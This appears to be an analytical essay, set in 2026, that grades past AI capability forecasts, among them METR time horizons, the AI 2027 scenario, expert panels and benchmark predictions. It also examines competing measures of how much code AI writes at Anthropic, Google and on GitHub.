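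The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of seven months. That matches METR's long-run trend, but measured growth had already been faster for two years. A doubling time of 131 days would have given a forecast of 5.8 hours. The panel was far more cautious on another question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take about three years. Medians from two questions need not describe any one person's view, but together they imply a sharp slowdown that METR's data did not show.

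### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people who predicted AI scores for the end of that year. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The table also shows how many times the odds were expected to double, how many times they actually doubled, and when AI would have reached the forecast score if the odds had grown steadily.

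| Test | Start | Forecast | Result | Doublings forecast | Actual doublings | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6 months too late |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3 months too late |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.1 | 1.1 | none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.5 | 0.7 | about a year too early |

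The forecasters were also nearly right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where a score of 1 matches a human expert. They predicted a best score of 1.1, and the actual best was 1.13, though that result covers only five of the seven tasks.

Some forecasters explained their predictions. On Cybench, several had relied on a feeling that the test was hard and hadn't extrapolated from its earlier scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look like good hackers. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once a test reaches the steep part of its S-curve. But the starting score of 72% was already well past the halfway point, where an S-curve is steepest.

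The benchmark's ceiling may also have been lower than people assumed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and no others would score about 84%. Measured against that ceiling, the odds doubled 2.3 times in 2025, much as they did on other benchmarks. The ceiling is approximate, since models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. With a ceiling of 87%, the odds doubled 1.5 times. Either way, the forecast of 88% was probably higher than any model could score, so the error is weak evidence of how fast the models improved.

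Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. A person's accuracy over one year is therefore little help in judging whether to trust their forecast for the next fifteen.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made quantitative predictions that could later be checked. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same authors, estimates the pace of actual progress as a share of the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so models covered 2.5 of the 13 points, a pace of 19%. Across all the quantitative predictions, the estimated pace was about 65%.

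This figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Giving each category equal weight produced the figure of 58% to 66%, while giving each prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. There is a reasonable argument for the lower figure, because the forecasts had less uncertainty about how much computing power companies would have than about what models could do with it.

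The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which starts 21 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the period would run from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. The rise from 65% does not show that progress sped up, because the later grade leaves out old predictions. These include the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing power. The computing power predictions had mostly been accurate, so the net effect of the omissions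 is unclear.

The forecast for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research, also scored low. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the main reason was a revised estimate of the starting point. For example, suppose forecasters believe that uplift is 1.2 and predict 1.4 a year later. If they then decide that it was really 1.05 at the start and is now 1.25, it rose by the 0.2 they predicted. Measured from the original 1.2, it rose by only a quarter of that amount.

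The first grading found that time horizons at 80% success, as measured by METR, had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model, chosen from the runs that matched the scenario's dates. The originally published graph contained an error, and against its curve the pace was 66%. Even the 104% pace may not last, because the forecast curve steepens and is easy to match at the beginning. The same run reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's models in late 2026, inferred from benchmark scores, was roughly nine hours. That is 3.7 doublings short, or about 16 months of growth at 131 days per doubling.

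The scenario was also faster than its authors' own median forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario and December 2028 in the forecasting model. He had pushed his date back to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he now thinks the later date looks closer to the truth. The grade of 65% compares actual progress with the scenario, so it overstates the error in the authors' forecasts.

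### Schrittwieser's eight-hour day and Cotra's ten tasks

Schrittwieser wrote in September 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was right if "able" means succeeding half the time on METR's tasks of that length. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and for Claude Mythos Preview even the lower end of METR's confidence interval was above eight hours.

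His forecast was too optimistic at 80% success, where Mythos Preview's time horizon was only about three hours. It was also too optimistic for ordinary work, at least at OpenAI, where the 50% time horizon was about 2.2 hours in October 2026. If that horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach eight hours in the summer of 2027, a year later than he forecast.

He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it claimed expert-level performance on its own GDPval test. By that narrow measure, the prediction came true a year early. But GDPval consists of well-specified assignments, and METR reported in November 2026 that models were much weaker where success depended on judgment. An employer who wanted a model to replace an expert could reasonably say the prediction had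 not come true.

In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August, with help from two AI models, she graded these forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

AI had clearly done two of the five easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably make a simple visual novel, and a coherent four-minute film seemed likely by December. She couldn't tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party. The only harder task AI had arguably done was original research for a leading mathematics journal. It had proved new results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well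 enough to write the paper. No agent had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her stated probabilities implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by the end of December. With more than four months left, the count was already fairly close to those numbers, so her probabilities were good or slightly too low. Her full-year forecast for the 50% time horizon was worse, and looked clearly too low by early March.

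### The errors in time

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | Judgment | 52% on MATH by mid-2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| Survey reported by Epoch AI, start of 2025 | Judgment and trends | 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | 82% | 6 months too late |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Scenario | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | At least 6 months too early |
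| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Trend | Eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 | 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026 | 4 months too late at 50%, too early at 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, late 2025 | Judgment | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey | Nearly 5 years too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Judgment | 3.4 hours at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May | About 7 months too late |

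The multi-year errors all come from long-range forecasts, partly because a forecast for a date eight months away can't be more than eight months too late. Relative to the length of the forecast, the panel's error on time horizons was as bad as its error on programming problems, since models almost reached the predicted level within three weeks.

None of the forecasts in the table was years too early, although a forecast can be too early by any amount. But most of them are recent, and not enough time has passed to show whether a prediction of superintelligence by 2027 was years too early.

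### Trend fits against human judgment

In the 2022 tournament, the organisers compared human forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and it may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

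This result covers all 38 questions that had resolved, including ones on nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. On the four AI outcomes, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts. The tournament supports extending trends in general, but it doesn't show how well that works for AI.

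In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well trends predict AI performance by fitting curves to language models' scores and using them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. Tenfold growth takes about a year and a half if computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. Forecasts of the average across many tasks worked well over that range, but a forecast for one task could easily miss by as much as the Cybench forecast did. Owen's forecasts took the models' computing power as given, whereas someone forecasting future models would have to predict that too.

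*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates. The researchers extended the line three years, to October 2028. The forecast has held up so far, with the index still rising at close to its earlier pace in Epoch AI's measurements up to September 2026.

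A forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. METR's long-term trend was too low for later models, and its short-term trend was closer. The University of Pennsylvania's S-curve was also fitted to data, but it failed within weeks. People overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified when they extended trends, and underestimated it on Cybench when they ignored them. A simple fit to an average of many tests is probably the best starting point for a forecast a year or two ahead. Human judgment seems most useful for checking whether the test has a hidden ceiling and whether the trend's slope recently changed.

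### Why straight lines fail on test scores

Scores on a test can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ho and colleagues describe the score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ as

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. If capability rises steadily, the score therefore follows a logistic curve. It rises about 13 times as fast at 50% as at 2%, so a straight line drawn through the earliest scores will be far too flat.

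Forecasting the odds instead of the score fixes this, provided the model already solves some of the problems. At very low scores, the odds are unreliable too. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the record rose to 24%. That jump amounted to four doublings of the odds, compared with 1.1 doublings in all of 2025.

A score of zero can't be extrapolated by doubling the odds, because doubling zero still gives zero. Suppose a model fails all 50 problems on a test. Its true success rate could be as high as 5%, or it could be 0.1%. If the odds double every four months, as they roughly did on Cybench and OSWorld in 2025, a model at 5% reaches 50% in 17 months and a model at 0.1% takes 40 months. If no model yet has any of the skills the test requires, the wait could be much longer.

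Ho and colleagues' method has a related weakness. When nearly all models fail a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, so a forecast based on it would predict success too late. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and MATH both started around 7%, and forecasts for both were years too late.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, accepted that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence. But he argued that for tasks AI can't yet do, it misleads forecasters into expecting better versions of today's systems. His example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, so someone who extended its trends would have had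 no forecast for the abilities that mattered most by 2025.

Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough for any task a person can do. AI developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that finding one might take anywhere between the computation people have already spent on AI, perhaps $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, and $10^{45}$ operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. That range spans 15 to 19 factors of ten. If the required amount is equally likely to fall in any of them, and total computation grows by three factors of ten by 2030, the chance of success by then is 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because AI developers have options that evolution lacked.

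The weak step is spreading probability evenly over 15 or more factors of ten, which no evidence supports. Forecasts of this type have a poor record. Cotra's 2020 forecast also started from the brain's computing power. A comment below *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of the forecast, which found that she had predicted spending and chip prices well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Her forecast failed because she had extrapolated the 30% rate mainly from research on an easy image-recognition task, where there was little left to gain.

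Erdil is right that we can't tell from a trend when AI will first do something new. His own method gives such a wide range that it is mainly a reason to avoid confident predictions that something won't happen.

### How much the record can bear

Some forecasts are famous only because they came true. The best known is Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. The forecast is impressive, but nobody has collected the 2021 blog posts that got those years wrong, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy was skill. Contests and panels avoid this selection effect.

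Many forecasters also grade themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed beforehand, since forecasters can raise their scores by making safer predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade. Since "on track" is a judgment about the future, seven of the eight remain unsettled.

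Loose wording lets graders reach different verdicts on the same facts. The AI 2027 team credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, while *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80% and calls the forecast remarkably close. The higher score probably comes from giving the model several attempts at each problem. Using that score raises progress on the benchmark from 19% to 62% of the forecast pace. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was also loosely worded, because it didn't specify whose code.

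The forecasts are also far from independent. If the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the same advances in AI caused all of them, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43. The true figure must be much closer to 1 in 43, because the same few companies built models that improved on every test at once. Likewise, most of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 depended on how far reasoning models would go. The whole record may therefore contain only two or three separate surprises, which is weak evidence of a general bias. A slowdown in 2027 would make many forecasts look too fast at once, but that would be equally weak evidence.

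*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that too few AI forecasts have resolved to show how far anyone's probabilities can be trusted. The problem is worst for the most ambitious predictions. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and changing only the wording of the question can move such dates by 10 to 15 years.

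Short-term results don't yet help much with those questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to how likely they thought AI or other threats were to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

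## How forecasts of AI's share of code turned out

Forecasts of the share of code that AI writes are hard to grade, because people use "the share of code" for very different quantities. In the spring of 2026, these ranged from about 5% to over 80%. In principle, the share should be easier to forecast than a test score or a time horizon, because it can't exceed 100% and several companies have announced their own figures since 2024.

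### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still decide what to build and settle the overall design. That meant 90% between June and September 2025, and nearly everything by March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether to count every line a model produces or only the lines that programmers keep.

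ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the forecast to cover the whole industry and judged after six months that it had failed. One of its comparisons was Microsoft. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, had said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20% or 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. He seems to have meant all the company's code, old and new, so AI's share of the new code could have been much higher.

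Amodei defended the forecast by pointing to his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

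Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Drawing on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into codebases that other employees might use. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if single-use scripts were included, but he doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei to be including them.

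Readers couldn't check Greenblatt's private sources, but Anthropic's later statements support him. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. A spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It said its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction seven months earlier.

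The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining lines are code that ordinary programs generate automatically. If Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines, automatic tools 9% and people 9%, Claude would have written 90% of the lines not generated by automatic tools. Even with an official figure, a grader could put the crossing in May 2026 or later, depending on whether they count the automatically generated code.

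| What "the code" means | Evidence | Error against September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | About 90% by October 2025 | A month at most |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly small |
| All merged lines at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Probably about 10 months late |
| New code at Google | 75% in April 2026 | At least 7 months late |
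| Pull requests on GitHub | Over 40% in September 2026 | At least a year late |

The ten months in the third row come from extending Anthropic's figures. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. If it was 3%, the odds had to double 8.2 times for the share to reach 90%, and Amodei's forecast required a doubling every 11 to 22 days. From that release until May 2026, the odds doubled about every two months. At that pace, Claude's share would have reached 90% around the end of July 2026.

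Greenblatt had expected AI's share of code to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the original forecast, so by June 2026 at the latest. His estimate was close, although he made it after seven of those months had passed. He had doubted the original forecast from the start, and gave himself a little over one "bit" of credit against Amodei, where one bit means having assigned twice as much probability to what happened.

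Amodei made a more ambitious forecast in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That range ends in January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its four- to eight-hour research tasks without help, so the forecast would come true across the industry only with very fast progress.

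### Google's three figures

Google has published the longest series of figures on AI's share of new code for a single large company. More than a quarter of its new code came from AI in October 2024 (McKenna, 2024). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% for April 2026.

The first two figures can be used to forecast the third. If Google reached 50% in October 2025, its share doubled in a year. Extending that growth by six months gives 62.5% with a straight line, 63.4% with a logistic curve capped at 100%, and 70.7% with an exponential. The exponential came closest to the actual 75%, but it reaches 100% another six months later, in October 2026, and the share can't grow beyond that.

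Nobody outside Google knows when the share reached 50%, which weakens the test. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said it happened "last fall". *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the finance chief was still describing the share as "nearly half" late in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Half of Google’s software development now AI-generated* reports that she put it at as much as half when Alphabet, Google's parent company, presented its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. Moving the date by a month or two changes the forecasts for April 2026 considerably.

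| Google reaches 50% in | Straight line | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 65.9% | 66.8% | 77.7% |
| October 2025 | 62.5% | 63.4% | 70.7% |
| December 2025 | 57.1% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

The exponential's forecast changes by almost 17 points down the column. The straight line and the logistic curve differ by less than one point within any row, so three rounded figures can't distinguish between them. Pichai gave an intermediate figure in April 2025, "well over 30 percent", but it fits all three rules, which imply 35% to 38% for that month given a share of 50% in October 2025.

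The figures suggest that adoption sped up. The odds of Google's code being AI-generated rose from 1 to 3 (25%) in October 2024 to 1 to 1 (50%) a year later and 3 to 1 (75%) in April 2026, tripling in about twelve months and again in about six. A single logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits all three points only if Google reached 50% in July 2025 rather than in autumn. A change in tools could explain the speedup. Early coding assistants suggested lines and completed functions, while newer agents change several files and run tests on their own.

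A change in how Google counts AI-generated code could also explain it. Pichai's April 2026 statement, quoted by Singh in *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, covers code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". If an engineer rewrites half of a function that an agent drafted, Google needs a rule for how much of it to credit to AI, and a small change in that rule could move the share by several percentage points. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule stayed the same.

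Google stopped providing figures just as the forecasts were about to diverge. Extrapolating from only the last two points to October 2026 gives 90% on a logistic curve, 100% on a straight line and an impossible 113% on an exponential. That month Pichai said the percentage was no longer a meaningful measure, because AI now influences nearly every line of Google's code. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that the company prefers to track its engineers' productivity and the quality of their code. That is reasonable for managing engineers, but it leaves forecasters without data on how Google's curve bends near 100%.

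### Commits and pull requests on GitHub

Activity on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, gives a broader view than one company's announcements. Programmers save their work as commits, each containing a set of changes. To add changes to a shared project, they usually open a pull request, which somebody can review before merging it. Agents often sign their commits and pull requests, so outsiders can count them.

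On 5 February 2026, Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published that day by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that it would write more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year. To reach 20%, its share would have to double 2.3 times in 329 days, or once every 4.7 months.

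The trend at the time was faster than that. According to Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits*, Claude Code wrote 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits (about 0.7%) in the week of 29 September 2025, and 2.6 million of 57.8 million (4.5%) in the week of 16 March 2026. Its share had doubled about every two months, and at that pace it would have passed 20% in late July. O'Laughlin and colleagues had therefore allowed for a considerable slowdown.

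Two measurements of a small share, taken weeks apart, are a poor way to estimate its growth, because rounding can change the result substantially. The rise from 4% in early February to 4.5% in mid-March implies a doubling time of seven and a half months, which would delay the crossing to the summer of 2027. But SemiAnalysis may have rounded its February figure up. If the true share was 3.6%, the doubling time was four months and the forecast was on course.

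Data on pull requests suggest that Claude Code kept growing quickly. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of public GitHub activity, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to 27 September 2026. In a later week it counted about 1.6 million pull requests from Claude Code and roughly 0.5 million from the other agents it follows. If Claude Code's share of agent pull requests was similar in September, it opened about a quarter of all the sampled pull requests. That would be above the 20% SemiAnalysis forecast, but that forecast was for commits, and an agent's share of commits can differ greatly from its share of pull requests.

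GitHub's annual report, Octoverse 2026, covers pull requests across the whole site. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March and more than 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub can only count agents it detects, so it treats these figures as minimums. Over that period, the odds that an agent wrote a pull request's first draft doubled about every three and a half months. If that pace continues, the share would reach half around late November 2026.

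The number of these pull requests grew even faster than their share. GitHub received about 4 million from agents in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu*. An exponential through those two figures gives about 72 million for September 2026. The actual number was 110 million, so the forecast was about a third too low.

A forecast of the share made from the same figures would have been far too high. Agents opened 17% of pull requests in March, so GitHub must have received roughly 100 million that month. Assuming that total would hold steady, a forecaster would have predicted that agents would open 72% of pull requests by September. Instead the total grew to as many as 275 million. Pull requests with no detected agent nearly doubled, from about 83 million to as many as 165 million. People may have opened more because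 AI helped them work faster, or agents may have opened some undetected. Either way, forecasting AI's share requires forecasting the total as well as AI's part of it.

Sources disagree even on the total number of commits. Anthropic cites roughly one billion commits on GitHub in 2025, while Rojas gives 12.9 billion for the twelve months to September 2025. The periods overlap by nine months, so the two counts must cover different activity. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists 1.4 billion commits for April 2026, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. A 150% rise from August to September would be extraordinary, and the monthly figures are hard to reconcile with GitHub's total of 34.3 billion for the year, so they may also mix two ways of counting. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms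 expand capacity* gives a safer, year-on-year comparison, reporting more than five times as many commits in September 2026 as in September 2025, and nearly four times as many merged pull requests.

### Why the answers range from 5% to 80%

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the following figures all accurately described how much software AI was writing, within about ten weeks of each other in the spring of 2026.

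| Measure | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic | May | Over 80% |
| New code at Google | April | 75% |
| Code at Snap | April | 65% |
| Pull requests on GitHub begun by an agent | March | 17% |
| Pull requests in a million critical open-source projects | May | 10% |
| Public commits on GitHub by any AI coding tool | Mid-March | About 5% |

Much of the range comes from the choice of organisations. Anthropic and Google sell coding tools and have good reasons to use them heavily. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) also gives Snap's figure and reports that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of the year. Companies with low shares have less reason to announce them. The open-source projects are closer to the low end because their maintainers have to be careful with code that other software depends on.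 Even there, agents' share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

Part of the difference also comes from how AI use is detected. The GitHub measures mainly detect agents that leave a signature, so they usually miss code that a programmer accepts as a suggestion while typing or pastes in from a chatbot. The company figures may include that code. This helps explain how agents could begin 17% of pull requests in the same month that AI tools wrote only about 5% of public commits, although the first figure probably also covers private projects.

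Surveys can include AI use that leaves no trace in the code, but they depend on people's guesses. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 people who write code or manage programmers about their work in 2025. Their average estimate was that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Significantly assisted" could include a function that a person wrote and AI corrected. A study by Daniotti and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026, examined the code itself. It found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that Americans put on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries, Nolan reports.

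AI's share also varies by programming language and industry. In Octoverse, AI took part in about 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Over 40% of public projects in mining, healthcare and agriculture mentioned AI, but agents opened fewer than 3% of pull requests.

A forecast that "AI will write half of all code by 2026" would therefore be correct at Google, wrong in critical open-source projects and impossible to check for the world as a whole. A checkable forecast would have to name the organisations, the unit of measurement and the method for detecting AI-written code, as O'Laughlin and colleagues mostly did.

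### Code that nobody would otherwise have written

AI can write a high share of code without replacing the same share of human work, because the total amount of code is not fixed. Suppose a team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand starts using an agent that adds 9,000 more, mostly tests and small tools the team would never have had time to write. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but people write as much as before. If a line from the agent is on average a twentieth as useful as a handwritten one, the team's useful output has risen by 45%.

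The eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each Anthropic engineer contributes allows a rough check of how much of Claude's code was additional, rather than a replacement for code people would have written. If Claude wrote 80% of the merged lines in the second quarter of 2026, the other 20% came to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the other lines to fall below the 2024 level. Some of those other lines were generated automatically, and some were Claude's but the company failed to attribute them, so people may well have written less by hand than in 2024. Still, most of Claude's code must have been additional, because it was more than six times what an engineer produced in 2024.

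Some of this extra code is plainly valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Other extra code may be worth much less. New projects accounted for about 55% of all GitHub commits from June 2026 onwards, and many new projects never get any users.

### More code and more output

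Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the company's code. A reader objected that programmers are still responsible for what they merge, so he would be surprised by less than a fourfold gain unless code quality had collapsed. But some sound code adds little value. Greenblatt's examples include a web page for viewing experiment results, which an engineer might now build because it takes ten minutes.

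Engineers also do many things besides writing code. If writing takes 40% of their time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make them only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The gain is smaller still if people have to spend more time checking what the AI wrote.

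Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as engineers produce more code, and it now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. That saves people some work, but the other bugs would still have had to be found another way. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, so it was probably less than half of the eightfold rise in lines of code.

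The evidence from reviews on GitHub is more mixed. In September 2026, people or automated systems merged 90% of the pull requests started by agents within two weeks, compared with 86% of the others. In February, the rate for agents was 83%, slightly below the rate for the others. Agents' work may have improved, or reviewers may have become less strict as the number of requests grew. Agents' pull requests are also more likely to change several files (87% of them do, compared with 79% of the others), so each may take more effort to check properly.

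According to Google's latest figures, which Pichai reported, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse a third fewer in the first four weeks after they began using Argon, a new coding agent. Mint notes that this doesn't establish how much of the improvement AI caused or whether it will last. If Argon was responsible, AI's share of code would have been a poor guide to the gain, because AI already wrote at least three-quarters of Google's new code and the share had little room left to grow.

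### Which crossings were foreseeable

A forecaster with public information could have predicted Google's progress to within several months. The table shows the dates each rule would have predicted for the next two crossings, using only figures for earlier dates. It treats "well over 30 percent" in April 2025 as 33%.

| Threshold | Last figure used | Straight line | Logistic | Exponential | Reached |
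|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | April 2025 | May 2026 | March 2026 | January 2026 | Autumn 2025 |
| 75% | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 |

All six dates are too late, but none by much more than half a year. If Pichai's "well over 30 percent" meant 35%, the dates for 50% move about three or four months earlier, close to the actual date. Once the share had reached a quarter, even someone extrapolating linearly could have seen that Google would soon pass half.

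The series looks more predictable now than it was. The rise from 50% to 75% took about half as long as the rise from 25% to 50%, and nothing in the figures up to October 2025 suggested that it would. People who see 25%, 50% and 75% tend to notice the equal steps, and hindsight bias makes a straight line seem to have been the obvious forecast.

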